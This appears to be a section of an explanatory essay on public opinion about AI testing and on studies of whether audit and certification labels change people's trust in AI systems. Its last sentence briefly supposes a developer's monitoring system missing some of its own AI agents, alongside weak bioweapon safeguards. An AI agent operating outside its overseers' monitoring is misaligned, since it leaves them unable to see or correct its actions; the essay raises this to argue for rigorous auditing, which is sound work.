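Far fewer people had a view when Verasight asked about a real case. In June 2026, during the dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model, it asked people whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe. While 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% trusted the government more, twice the share that trusted Anthropic more.

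In the same month, 68% of American adults told Gallup they were very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI. Most of them have probably used a chatbot, but using one reveals little about who tested it or how.

The AI Policy Institute asked voters about the American testing centre by name. 64% supported giving it a permanent basis in law and 20% weren't sure, even though the institute had explained what the centre was and what it did. Because of that explanation, the answers don't show how many people had already heard of the centre. The institute didn't mention that officials had just told the centre to stop publishing its findings, which might have made some voters keener to protect it by law and others less inclined to trust it.

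To give an informed answer, people would need to know at least who pays the tester, what the tester can see and whether it can publish unfavorable findings. A pollster could give half the sample these facts about a real evaluator and compare their answers with those of the other half. This would show whether people care about the terms of a test or only about who carries it out.

### What auditors and other practitioners want

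For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed people involved in algorithmic auditing. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports that those surveyed thought AI audits should be mandatory, but 53% supported this only for high-stakes systems. Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommended that the law require both independent audits against clearly defined standards and disclosure of the key findings. They also suggested formally evaluating auditors and perhaps accrediting them, an idea that California's registry now partly adopts.

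Auditors would get more work if audits became compulsory, so their support is unsurprising. The finding that about half would limit the requirement to high-stakes systems is more informative, since this limit would give them fewer clients. The survey predates the frontier AI laws and covered auditing of algorithms in general, so it can't show what people who test frontier models think of the access that Illinois offers.

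Practitioners interviewed about labels for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) had mixed feelings about letting companies certify themselves. One wanted a central issuer so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". OwnYourAI, a consultancy, summarises another study in which experts and lay people agreed that high-risk AI needs mandatory certification, frequent checks and stronger government oversight. Interviews like these help explain why people hold a view, but they can't show how common it is.

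### Whether a label changes trust

Most people will never read an audit report, so a label may be all they see of the audit. Scharowski and colleagues tested how a label affected the trust of 302 Swiss adults. Each person chose two imaginary uses of AI, one low-stakes, such as comparing prices, and one high-stakes, such as diagnosing an illness. They rated their trust in each system from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced a real certificate, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, and asked participants to rate both systems again as if each had earned it.

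With the label, average trust rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes cases and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones, and willingness to use the systems rose by about eight and five points respectively. The gains were larger where trust was lower, but people still trusted a labelled high-stakes system less than an unlabelled low-stakes one.

The real effect could be smaller than the study measured. There was no control group that gave two ratings without seeing a label, and people who have just read about a certificate can easily guess which answer the researchers expect. Participants also rated imaginary systems, so they risked nothing by saying they would trust one.

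*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a later experiment, found that seals generally didn't affect trust in an AI system, except among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. If the finding is right, a newly designated IVO that few people have heard of will reassure hardly anyone at first, even if its work is excellent, while a well-known accountancy firm might reassure many more people with a weaker audit.

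*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on software that gives investment advice, reports that earlier studies also disagree. Some found that labels had no effect, while others found that seals on shopping websites increased trust. The paper also describes a "trust tipping point", below which a label can raise trust in a system and above which it adds nothing. If so, labels raise trust most in the less trustworthy systems, which is useful only if the certifier has rejected the bad ones.

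### Responding to the audit or to the label

The Swiss study suggests that people don't pay close attention to what a label certifies. The Digital Trust Label has 35 criteria, covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Some of the 12 people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed pointed out that the label gives no figures for how often the AI is right, and that this could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 said the category "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected. In the main survey, just 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns. Yet trust increased in every scenario, including medical diagnosis, where patients presumably care a lot about accuracy.

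Wischnewski and colleagues similarly found that participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the AI system, but understood these seals least.

A label's value depends on how well the audit separates good systems from bad ones. Suppose 50 of 100 systems are safe. If a careful auditor labels 45 of the safe systems and 5 of the unsafe ones, 90% of the labelled systems are safe. If a lenient auditor labels 45 safe systems and 45 unsafe ones, its label is useless to buyers, because a labelled system is no more likely to be safe than one picked at random. If both labels raise trust by nine points, a survey that measured only trust would score the auditors equally, even though the lenient one misled the public instead of helping it.

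Researchers could test whether people can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one by giving both the same label, describing each audit accurately, and comparing the ratings. Scharowski and colleagues used one label with one set of criteria, so they couldn't make this comparison.

People may still correct their trust after using a system. Magdalena Wischnewski, of the Research Center for Trustworthy Data Science and Security in Germany, and three colleagues reported an experiment on this with 644 participants in *Certified But Imperfect* (2026). According to a summary by OwnYourAI, certification at first made people more trusting and less vigilant, but the effect faded as they used the system. Trust fell more sharply when a certified system proved unreliable than when an uncertified one did, because the certificate had raised expectations.

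This gives certifiers a reason to be strict, but only about faults that users can notice. Someone who asks a certified chatbot for directions will soon find out if it is often wrong. The same person could use it for years without learning that its safeguards against helping with biological weapons are weak, or that its developer's monitoring system misses some of the company's own agents.
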